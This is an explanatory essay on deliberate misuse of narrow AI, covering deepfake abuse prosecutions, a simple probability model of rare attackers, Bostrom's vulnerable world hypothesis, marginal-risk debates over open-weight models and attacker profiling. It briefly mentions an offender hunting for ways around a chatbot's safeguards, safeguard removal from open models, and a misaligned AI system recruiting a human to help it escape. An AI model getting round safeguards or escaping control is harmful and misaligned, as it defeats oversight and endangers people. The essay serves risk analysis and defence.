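# Deliberate misuse of narrow AI: how a few bad actors can cause serious harm when most AI is benign

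## The claim and the terms it uses

Deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence is the use of an AI system to cause harm intentionally. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI is instead about systems that fail, or very capable systems that pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. The argument about misuse is that a small minority of people who build or adapt AI to do harm can create serious risk even if almost every AI system is harmless, and that some of the harms require only a specialised system, without general intelligence.

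A recent case illustrates the claim on a small scale. On 9 September 2026, a court in Seoul sentenced a 30-year-old student to 18 months in prison. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese student sentenced to 18 months’ jail in S. Korea* that he had spent six months using AI to put the faces of seven people, some of them colleagues from his university laboratory, onto sexually explicit pictures and videos. The court counted 1,141 files, about six a day. He had no criminal record, and the court found no evidence that he had distributed anything, but a lawyer for five of the victims described their continuing fear and trauma.

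Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts wrote or advised on. The good behavior of nearly all those users did not help those seven people. Seven is also a low number of victims for one offender. *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors* (Croft, 2026) reports that a man who had stocked drink machines in schools in Georgia received 40 years in prison after officials counted over 150 victims.

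The argument has five premises:

1. Some people want to do harm.
2. Some of those people can get the tools.
3. Some serious harms need only narrow AI.
4. The number of benign systems does not limit the damage that a harmful one can do.
5. Benign systems do not reliably cancel that damage.

If all five premises are true, a few people can do serious harm in a world of mostly benign AI. The premises show only that such harm is possible. They don't specify its probability or size, so they fit a world where it is rare and also one where it is common but small. "Serious" can also describe harm on very different scales. What the student did was serious for seven people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the approach of the AI company Google DeepMind, reserves "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity. The same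 five premises can be applied to either kind of harm, and the evidence for the smaller kind is far better.

### Narrow does not mean weak

Narrow AI is built or tuned for one kind of task, such as making images, designing molecules or recognising objects. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many unrelated tasks. The two differ in generality, which means the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does each one.

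Narrow AI can outperform people at specific tasks. In 2016 the AI scientist Yann LeCun wrote on Facebook that a $30 toy will beat you at chess, and his other examples included systems that pick out one face among millions. Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that, within about five years, the best image-recognition systems had gone from labelling around 70% of a standard set of pictures correctly to 98%, compared with 95% for people. They expected AI to overtake people in many narrow domains first.

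A narrow system can be dangerous even if it is no better than a person at its task, because it may be cheaper. Brundage and colleagues call a system "efficient" if, once trained, it does a task faster or at lower cost than a human, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. A face-recognition system is both, since its owner can run it on any number of camera feeds for much less than the cost of paying human analysts. A skilled retoucher could presumably have made any one of the student's 1,141 files by hand, but few would have made six a day.

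Definitions of "narrow" vary. Bengio and colleagues class image generators and AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. That is a reasonable use of the term, but both are narrow under the definition above. An image generator can draw anything, for example, but it cannot debug a program or plan a journey. Someone who prefers the wider label could say that the harm in Seoul came from general-purpose AI, which would seem to undermine the premise about narrow AI.

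The premise concerns the abilities a harm requires, so it can hold even when the tool has many other uses. Putting one person's face on another person's body takes a single ability. Investigators found that the student had also looked for ways around the safeguards in Grok, a general-purpose chatbot. Even if he had made every file with Grok, he would have needed only that one ability.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

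Shah and colleagues sort the risks of AI partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent, for example a hacker who has an AI system help him attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system does, and it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, though they use "knowingly" very broadly. In a mistake, no one has bad intent. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause an outage because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They add structural risks, which arise from the way many people, organisations and systems interact, and which changing any one of them alone would not have prevented.

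Sorting risks this way is practical because testing a product more carefully helps against mistakes but does little against a person who is trying to make it do damage. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap, giving the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human to help it escape.

Their definition of misuse requires the user to act against the developer's intent. This works for a company worried about its customers, but it leaves out anyone who trains a model for a harmful purpose, since that person is both developer and user. In this report, misuse therefore means use by a person who intends the harm, whatever the developer wanted. A bad actor is a person, group or state that intends harm or accepts it in pursuit of another aim. This includes a fraudster who wants money and has no interest in anyone's suffering.

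If the intent lies in the person, then for many tools the claim that "most AI is benign" is about how most people use them. We can learn little about that by counting harmless models, because the same model can be used for benign or harmful purposes. Brundage and colleagues observe that a drone that delivers packages need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Some software does have a harmful purpose of its own, such as the "nudify" apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people.

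### Three routes to a harmful system

A bad actor can build a system from scratch, adapt a model someone else has released, or abuse a service a company hosts. These routes differ in cost and in who can interfere.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. That limits this route to rich companies and states. A narrow system usually needs much less data and computing power because it has to learn only one kind of task. The know-how is also seldom secret. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that other people reproduce many new AI algorithms within days or weeks of publication.

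Adapting an existing model is even cheaper, because the original developer has already paid for most of the training. The starting point is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to Bengio and colleagues, such models are hard to police because the developer cannot recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily than in a hosted product, and they can run the modified model where nobody is watching.

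Abusing a hosted service takes the least skill. *Topeka Man Sentenced to 25 Years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Kansas, describes a man who uploaded photographs of women and children he knew to a publicly available AI platform and used AI to turn them into hundreds of depictions of child sexual abuse. The company that runs the service still has some control, because it can train the model to refuse, monitor requests, and restrict the model's riskiest abilities to vetted users, as Shah and colleagues recommend.

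Offenders don't necessarily keep to one product. A man in Columbus, Ohio, had installed more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. If one company had closed his account, he would have lost only one of dozens of tools. He was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, including fake ones. 404 Media reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that investigators found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices, and that he received 15 years in prison.

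### How the idea developed

In 2016 Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered LeCun that he knew of nobody who was concerned about malevolent AI. The concern, he wrote, was with systems whose goals harm people incidentally. A reader named Erfan Noury complained under the post that both camps talked only about artificial general intelligence, when a narrow system could also be a great threat and might be easier to create. He granted that critics might consider that threat orders of magnitude smaller, but argued that the possibility of nuclear war is no reason to put up with ordinary missiles.

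That same year, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) addressed malice directly in *Unethical Research*. They separated the unintentional ways an AI system could become malevolent from the intentional ones, and listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create such a system on purpose. The list includes militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, hackers and doomsday cults. It also includes people who deny that AI is risky and ignore caution to prove it, though they intend no harm and are not bad actors in the sense above. Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote that the important thing was how common the attempts would be and how many people would be behind them, but their list includes no estimate of either.

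They mostly had in mind a general AI that could stage coups and dominate markets. Their remark on open code has held up better. They warned that wide distribution might let people without much technical skill convert a safe AI product into a malevolent one, which is the adaptation route. They saw no clear solution and also thought that secret, proprietary code made things worse.

Brundage and colleagues, whose report grew out of a 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford, considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They divided it into threats to digital security (hacking and online deception), physical security (attacks with drones and other machines) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings). They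 expected that, without adequate defences, AI would expand existing threats (more attackers, more attacks, more targets), introduce new ones, and make the typical attack more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. They gave an economic reason for this and also a psychological one, which was that people may be more willing to attack if they can do it anonymously and without seeing the victim.

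They also excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise between parties without malice, such as a race among developers to cut corners on safety. They discussed the long term only briefly. Their scheme has no separate domain for biology, though they cite the debate over publishing risky pathogen research as a model for AI researchers.

By 2026, deliberate misuse was officially recognised as a category of AI risk. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warn that these classes can overlap. They list four kinds of malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Biological risk is an addition to the 2018 scheme, while physical attack, one of that scheme's three categories, no longer has its own heading.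 The change is partly a matter of scope, since a report on general-purpose AI is unlikely to cover a targeting system that only recognises objects.

### Which premises people dispute

Hardly anyone denies that some people want to do harm, but it is unclear how many belong to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to do harm on a very large scale. People can also clearly get tools for making fake images. Bengio and colleagues report that many of these tools are free or cheap, and that people can use them anonymously and without technical expertise. For biological and chemical weapons, software is only part of what an attacker needs, and Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold people back.

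Narrow AI is enough to cause harms at the lower end of the scale, as the court cases over sexual images show, but people disagree about whether it is enough to cause the most serious ones. LeCun held that taking over the world would require a general intelligence designed to be malevolent. Even if he is right, a specialised system might still help someone kill a great many people. Whether it could is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the weapon.

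Benign systems do not limit the damage merely by being numerous. This is close to a truism, since adding a million honest users lowers the average harm per user without reducing the harm done by the worst one. Critics rarely dispute this, but they have more to say about whether harmless systems could limit the damage by being used for defence. LeCun suggested, in a passage he marked as not really serious, that a specialised AI could defeat a malevolent general one. Brundage and colleagues called automated defence one of the best protections against automated hacking, but denied that it was a panacea, especially outside the digital domain. A perfect detector of fake images, for example, would have given the victims in Seoul no new information, because they already knew the files were fake. The value of defence against cyberattacks is much less clear, and Bengio and colleagues leave it uncertain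 whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

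## Why a small share of harmful users can decide the risk

A tool can pose a lot of risk even when almost all of the people able to use it are harmless. If 99.9999% of them would never misuse it, a group of a million still contains, on average, one person who would. The risk from that person depends on how likely they are to succeed and how much harm one success would do.

Let N be the number of people able to attempt some harm over a given period, p the share of them who try, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of successful attacks, written here as λ (the Greek letter lambda):

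λ = N × p × s

The chance that any one of these people carries out no successful attack is 1 − ps. If they act independently, the chance that all N of them carry out none is (1 − ps)^N, which is very close to e^(−λ) when ps is small (e is a constant, about 2.718). So the chance of at least one successful attack is about

1 − e^(−λ)

Suppose N is one million, p is one in a million, and every attempt succeeds (s = 1). Then λ = 1, and the chance of at least one successful attack is 63%. One attacker per million is an average, so some groups of a million users contain none and others contain two or three, which keeps the chance below 100%. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, λ falls to 0.1 and the chance falls to 9.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and p in particular is hard to estimate for any serious harm.

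If nine million more people get the tool and all of them are harmless, N is ten times as large and p is a tenth of what it was, so λ stays the same. With s = 1, the risk is still 63%, even though the share of harmless users has risen to 99.99999%. If the newcomers instead include the same share of harmful users as the first million, λ rises to 10 and an attack is almost certain. We therefore can't determine the risk from the number of users alone.

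AI can also increase the number of people able to attempt the harm. If a task takes years of specialist training, N might be a thousand. With p at one in a million and s at 1, the chance of an attack is then 0.1%. If a tool lets a million untrained people do the same task, the chance rises to 63%, even though people are no more likely to be malicious than before.

The chance of success, s, can change just as much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models a cyberattack as a series of phases that must all succeed, so s is the product of the chances for each phase. With five phases at 50% each, s is about 3%. If a tool raises each chance to 80%, s rises to about 33%, roughly ten times as high. Defenders can keep s near zero by making one phase almost certain to fail, however much the tool helps with the others.

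### Harms that add up, and harms that need one success

With fraud, the losses from separate crimes add up, so the expected loss is λ multiplied by h, the average harm per success. Cybercrime works in much the same way. Anterola and colleagues cite 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024 with losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. They treat that total as a lower bound and put worldwide damage at around $500 billion a year, though the estimate they rely on has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A single crime barely changes totals of this size. If half the offenders gave up and the rest carried on as before, losses would fall by about half. The harm from fake sexual images also adds up, since it grows with each victim.

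A pathogen that can cause a pandemic is different because it spreads by itself after release. One success may be enough, and a second adds much less harm than the first, so the risk depends mainly on the chance of at least one success. If λ, the expected number of successes, is 0.1 per year for a fraud, someone succeeds about once a decade and hardly anyone notices. For a pandemic, the same λ means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe each year. Over ten years, the expected number of successes reaches 1, and the chance of at least one rises to 63%.

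### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

The best-known argument about harms on this scale is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball.

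Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. He thinks they could not have kept it secret. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, they would have had to explain why, which would have spread the idea further. Others would have worked it out for themselves, and some of them would have talked.

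He gives the general reason in a footnote, applying the same arithmetic to leaks. If many people can each act alone, and each has some independent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them acts approaches 100% as their number grows. This holds even if they all have good aims, because a single person with bad judgment can publish.

In Bostrom's easy-nuke scenario, bringing down civilisation would take hundreds of people each destroying a city, but they would not need to coordinate. He expects a large population to include hundreds of people with some motive, such as ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment would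 deter them. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people.

Easy nukes are what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. His definition of a Type-1 vulnerability assumes a world like ours, where states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely.

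A technology can meet this definition by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people would need a year to build. If the weapon is a small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape and the world might not count as vulnerable. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, the world does count as vulnerable, because only one team has to succeed. λ has to reach the hundreds before a weapon that destroys one city devastates civilisation, but for a weapon that can kill billions, a λ of 1 gives a 63% chance of that outcome.

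This argument depends on widespread access. Bostrom observes that if only one actor in a million would choose to launch a nuclear first strike when able to, it would not be very alarming for a handful of actors to have that ability. He counts nine nuclear-armed states, and with N at nine, λ would be about 0.00001. Even here N is open to dispute, since he also notes that many people within a state may be able to launch a nuclear attack.

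### What halving the number of dangerous people achieves

Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of dangerous people would do surprisingly little against Type-1 vulnerabilities. He suggests that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would plausibly cut the risk by 5% or 10%. He explains his reasoning in words but leaves out the calculation, which is short.

Let M be the number of people who are willing and able to attack, and K the number of attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. Nobody knows K in advance. If the technology lets one person kill a million others, about 1,200 attackers could kill 15% of a world population of eight billion. If it lets one person kill a hundred million, 12 would be enough, and if it lets one person kill everybody, K is 1. Bostrom proposes treating each power of ten as about equally likely, so if K could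 lie anywhere across D powers of ten, each has a probability of 1/D.

Halving M prevents devastation only if M attackers would have been enough and M/2 are too few, which means that K has to lie between M/2 and M. On a scale of powers of ten, the distance from any number to its double is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. The probability that K falls in that gap is therefore

reduction in risk = 0.30 / D

This gives 10% for D = 3 and 5% for D = 6, which are Bostrom's two figures.

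These figures are percentage points. They amount to a 10% or 5% cut in the risk itself only if M is near the top of the range, where devastation was almost certain before the halving. If M is in the middle of the range, the risk before halving is about 50%, so taking away ten points removes a fifth of it. If M is more than twice the largest possible K, halving M does not reduce the risk.

Bostrom's figures also assume that a Type-1 vulnerability already exists. If the technology is harder to use, the result can be very different. The table shows the effect of halving λ when one success is enough to cause the harm. The effect is the same whether N, p or s halves.

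| λ before | Chance of at least one success | Chance after halving λ | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 39.3% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 8% |

Halving λ almost halves the risk when successful attacks are unlikely, but barely reduces it when so many people are trying that one of them is nearly sure to succeed. Bostrom's pessimism therefore applies to technologies that are already easy to use and widespread. His general remedy for these is to make preventive policing far more effective. He makes an exception for the early years of a dangerous biotechnology, when perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory could use it. Screening job applicants more closely could then reduce the risk meaningfully and allow time for other measures.

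### Marginal risk

Some of the risk that λ measures would exist without AI. The part that an AI tool is responsible for is its marginal risk, the difference between expected harm with the tool and expected harm without it. For harms that add up, with 1 marking the values with the tool and 0 the values without it,

marginal risk = (N₁ × p₁ × s₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × s₀ × h₀)

Anterola and colleagues use essentially this formula, except that they count attempts per year directly, where the version here multiplies N by p.

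When a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe, how much a tool adds to the risk depends on how likely the catastrophe already was. A tool that doubles λ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the probability of catastrophe from 9.5% to 18.1%, but doubling λ from 5 to 10 adds less than one percentage point, because the catastrophe was nearly certain anyway.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the case for measuring marginal risk when judging open-weight models. Their complaint was that researchers who left the comparison unstated could reach completely different conclusions from the same facts. For example, an open language model can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, which sounds alarming, but the same information is available on the internet. They ask anyone who claims that a model adds risk to cover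 six points:

1. the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
2. the risk that exists without open models
3. the defences that exist without them
4. evidence of what the models add
5. how easily defences could adapt
6. the uncertainties and assumptions in the analysis

They checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They stress that this does not make the six studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the risk. I would be just as wary of concluding that a model is safe because a study did not measure the risk it adds.

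Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for finding software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools to do this for years, defenders could use such tools too, and the researchers knew of no evidence in early 2024 that malicious users had successfully automated the work with open models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 with older techniques, but open image models could be specialised in one particular person, and non-experts could use the result. The court cases of 2026 fit the judgment on images. The judgment on software flaws is out of date as a description of what AI can do, since Anterola and colleagues cite a system of AI agents that has since found 203 confirmed, previously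 unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. That system does not show that criminals have had the same success.

Any figure for marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. AI developers have no common baseline, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Some compare a new model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that marginal risk should also be given as an absolute number, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

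Comparison with competitors is the most contentious choice. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred to such comparisons explicitly or implicitly. A company might relax its protections after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones, arguing that this hardly changes the total risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline regulator accepting that argument from a company whose competitor had caused more deaths.

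Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose λ starts at 0.1 and each new model makes it 10% higher than it was with the models already available. The first release raises the chance of a catastrophe from 9.5% to 10.4%, which a developer could truthfully describe as a small marginal risk. After ten such releases, the chance is about 23%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI or with one that already contains the riskiest models available. In this example, comparing each model with a fixed baseline from before modern AI would show the whole increase.

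### Where the model is weakest

The formula for the chance of at least one success assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. Suppose ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 65%. If they all rely on the same method, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the probability is only 10%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but in the second case any success means that all ten succeed. Sharing a method therefore lowers the risk of a harm that needs only one success, but it could be worse for a society that can cope with only one attack at a time.

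The value of p also depends on how hard the harm is to carry out. Someone who would do harm on impulse may not be willing to spend a year preparing, so a tool that makes the harm easier can raise p along with N and s. If all three tripled, λ would be 27 times as high, which would raise a 1% chance of an attack to 24%. The value of p depends on the severity of the harm too. Bostrom sees some of the same motives among malicious hackers as among his imagined bombers, but thinks far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. The rate of common computer crime is therefore not a valid estimate of p for mass murder.

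Publicity may also change p. Bostrom expects more people to consider such an attack once the first one has shown that it is possible, though he offers no data for this. Governments would presumably respond with measures that could reduce N or s, so it is unclear whether λ would rise or fall after the first attack.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the kind of technology Bostrom describes is possible at all. He says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical of the related claim that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend in 2018 and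 found no strong one. Sandberg noted that the heavier weapons need big support teams. Hanson worries that policy built around very unlikely, extreme scenarios may turn out badly.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that we are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with policing and global governance as limited as they are now. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum, and takes the vulnerable one seriously partly because experts have missed such possibilities before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, declared that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds that vulnerability depends on circumstances as well as on the laws of physics. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly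 on how much immunity people already have.

Leahy's mistake shows that the lack of a past trend is weak evidence about discoveries nobody has made. But Sandberg's remark about support teams suggests that N has stayed small for existing weapons because a lone attacker has had to recruit people with the necessary skills, and most people won't help. AI would raise the risk most where it could do that team's work.

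## Who would do it, and how many of them there are

People choose a harm that serves their motive. A fraudster would lose income in a pandemic that killed or impoverished his victims. Someone who wants to end civilisation has little reason to steal money except to fund the attempt. To judge risk, it is therefore more useful to know how many people want a particular harm and could carry it out than to know the total number of "bad actors".

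The motives for misuse fall roughly into five groups: profit, sexual abuse and harassment, political violence, the aims of states, and destruction for its own sake. Among individuals and small groups, the more deaths a motive requires, the fewer people seem to have it and the less reliable the counts of them are.

### Profit, sexual abuse and harassment

Criminals who want money are probably the most common bad actors, but the statistics count crimes, not criminals. The 859,532 complaints the FBI received in 2024 could stem from a few thousand busy offenders or many more occasional ones. Some offenders are organized like companies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the ransomware gang Conti, which locked victims' computers and demanded payment, among attackers with budgets of $1 million to $10 million.

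Ordinary deterrence works, at least in principle, on people who misuse AI for profit. Better defences, blocked payments and a real chance of prison all make crime less profitable, though some offenders will look for easier victims. The profit motive also limits the harm, since few people could make money from mass death. Bostrom lists extortion among the reasons someone might destroy a city, but an extortionist usually gains more from the threat than from carrying it out.

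For sexual abuse and harassment, court cases give only a minimum number of offenders, because a victim may never learn that a fake image exists. The offenders in Seoul, Topeka and Columbus all knew some of their victims. People like them often have a job or a university place to lose, so the threat of punishment should deter them to some extent. But it only deters someone who expects to be caught, and a man who makes images at home and shows them to nobody may not.

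### Political violence and states

Terrorism is much rarer than fraud. The American Terrorism Study, one of the datasets Zhang uses, contains 1,360 cases from 1980 to 2016, or about 37 a year.

Most terrorists also want something that mass destruction would put out of reach. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. The threat of prison means little to a suicide bomber, but the organisation that sends him usually wants its own people to survive and its cause to win, and governments can threaten both. They have less to threaten when a group believes it is fighting the final battle of history and does not care whom it offends.

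States have far greater means, and there are few of them. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) estimates that about two people could end civilisation with nuclear weapons: the leaders of the United States and Russia. States generally want to survive, so the threat of retaliation can deter them.

How well the threat of retaliation restrains states depends on the technology. Bostrom notes that by the mid-1960s each superpower could expect to strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because its submarines were so hard to find. He imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track. The side that struck first might then have survived almost unharmed, and fear of the other side could have started a war that neither wanted. A state with ordinary motives can therefore become dangerous if technology makes attacking look safer than waiting. The threat of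 retaliation also deters espionage and propaganda less well, because the victim may not know who was responsible.

### Destruction for its own sake

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) tests who belongs in this group by asking who would deliberately press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. To want human extinction, a person would have to accept their own death and also want everyone else's. Torres calls this combination "true omnicide" and thinks it rules out nearly all states and political terrorists.

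The remaining people include those with a personal grievance that could grow into hatred of everyone, which Torres thinks is arguably the largest group. Some radical environmentalists believe the planet would be better off without humans, and some religious groups believe the world must be destroyed to be saved. Torres also includes negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering, because on some versions of that view the best outcome is a world with nobody left to suffer.

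The historical examples are less extreme than the people this category describes. Torres found no notable group that had combined suicide with the aim of killing everyone else. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial civilisation, not to exterminate humanity. Torres thinks it plausible that the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed a button that would kill everyone. That is a guess, because they never faced that choice and their willingness to murder classmates does not show that they would have murdered everyone on Earth.

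Punishment is unlikely to deter a person who expects to die in the attack. The remaining option is to make the attempt likely to fail, and so far most such attempts have failed by the attackers' own standards.

Torres later combined this approach with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom" in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023). Kemp starts from the question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. The answer could easily be someone who never wanted a catastrophe.

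### Why the worst intentions have mostly failed

Sceptics point out that the people who most want to cause mass death have usually lacked the skill, patience or organisation to do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of this view because it had much more of these than most such groups.

Aum mixed Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas. It expected a third world war that only people with great karma and those under the cult's protection would survive. In 1995 its members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway. According to Torres, the attack killed 12 people, sickened up to 5,000, and was an attempt to set off the apocalypse. Zhang estimates that the chemical programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. The September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, cost about $900,000, also in 2026 dollars.

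The cult also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them. It never obtained a nuclear weapon, and its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. These failures were partly due to how Aum was organised. It was a strict hierarchy whose one leader could order and fund a weapons programme without persuading anyone. But the loyal insiders who ran the work did so in secret, with few outsiders to check their results or point out what did not work.

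Money also does not buy experience quickly. Zhang draws on Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's study of weapons programmes, which found that they were limited by a lack of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn through practice and from each other and cannot fully write down. She distinguishes people who know the theory of a field very well from those who have practical experience with weapons, and a recruit with a good science degree may well belong to the first group.

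Aum Shinrikyo had money and spent years on its weapons programme, but it came nowhere near its goal. It still killed people with a chemical weapon, and it shows that a large, rich group with apocalyptic aims can exist. Anyone who counts on such groups being incapable has to assume that the next one will run its programme about as badly.

Most terrorists never try anything so ambitious. They mainly use guns and bombs and spend little. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Planning is often short too. In the American Terrorism Study, about half of the 272 cases with usable timings took 95 days or less.

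Terrorists may prefer familiar weapons because they are reliable and do what terrorists want, in which case better technical help from AI would change little. Or they may settle for familiar weapons because anything else is too difficult, in which case AI's help could change a lot. Low costs and short planning times are compatible with both explanations, but Columbine fits the second better. The two attackers had placed large bombs that failed to explode, and they shot dead all 13 of their victims. Torres notes that the bombs could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria.

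### What different attackers lack

"Incapacity" covers several different shortages, and AI may help with some but not others. Zhang's paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, gives a way to separate them. It describes an attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five levels:

- **Technical sophistication** is skill with AI itself, from writing prompts to changing a model's weights.
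- **Domain knowledge** is what the attacker already knows about the relevant field, such as biology or hacking.
- **Organisation** runs from a lone person or tiny cluster to an institution with a hundred or more members.
- **Infrastructure** means the equipment and computing the attacker can already use.
- **Money** is what the attacker could spend on more, from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- **Time** is how long the attacker will keep at it, from less than a day to more than six months.

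Zhang applies the scheme to two invented attackers: a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, and a group of five criminals who hack for money.

| Attribute | Radicalised researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Domain knowledge | 3 of 5, graduate training | 2 of 5, knows the basic concepts |
| Organisation | 1 of 5, alone | 2 of 5, informal leader |
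| Infrastructure | 2 of 4, shared university laboratory | 3 of 4, dedicated tools and systems |
| Money | 1 of 5, under $1,000 | 3 of 5, $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | 4 of 5, one to six months | 2 of 5, one day to a week |

Describing both the researcher and the criminals as "moderately capable" would obscure how differently AI would help them. The researcher already knows the subject, so Zhang expects AI to be more useful as a collaborator or planning aid than as a source of facts. The criminals have money and tools but know little about their targets, so AI would help them more by filling gaps in their knowledge. A test made up only of factual questions could therefore miss most of the help a model would give the researcher.

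The scheme is still rough. In both examples, the rating for technical sophistication is one level higher than the written description suggests. Zhang rates the researcher at level 2, which means they can run their own model, but describes them as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots. The difference affects who could intervene, because a company can refuse or report someone who depends on its chatbot, but not someone running their own model. The time levels also mix two measures. Zhang uses preparation time for terrorists, but for hackers uses the time they spent undetected inside a network (a median of 14 days in 2025).

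Zhang deliberately leaves motive out of the six attributes, so that they describe what attackers can do regardless of who they are. But someone with the same laboratory and the same six months is far more dangerous if they want a pandemic than if they want money, so a risk estimate needs to include both capability and motive.

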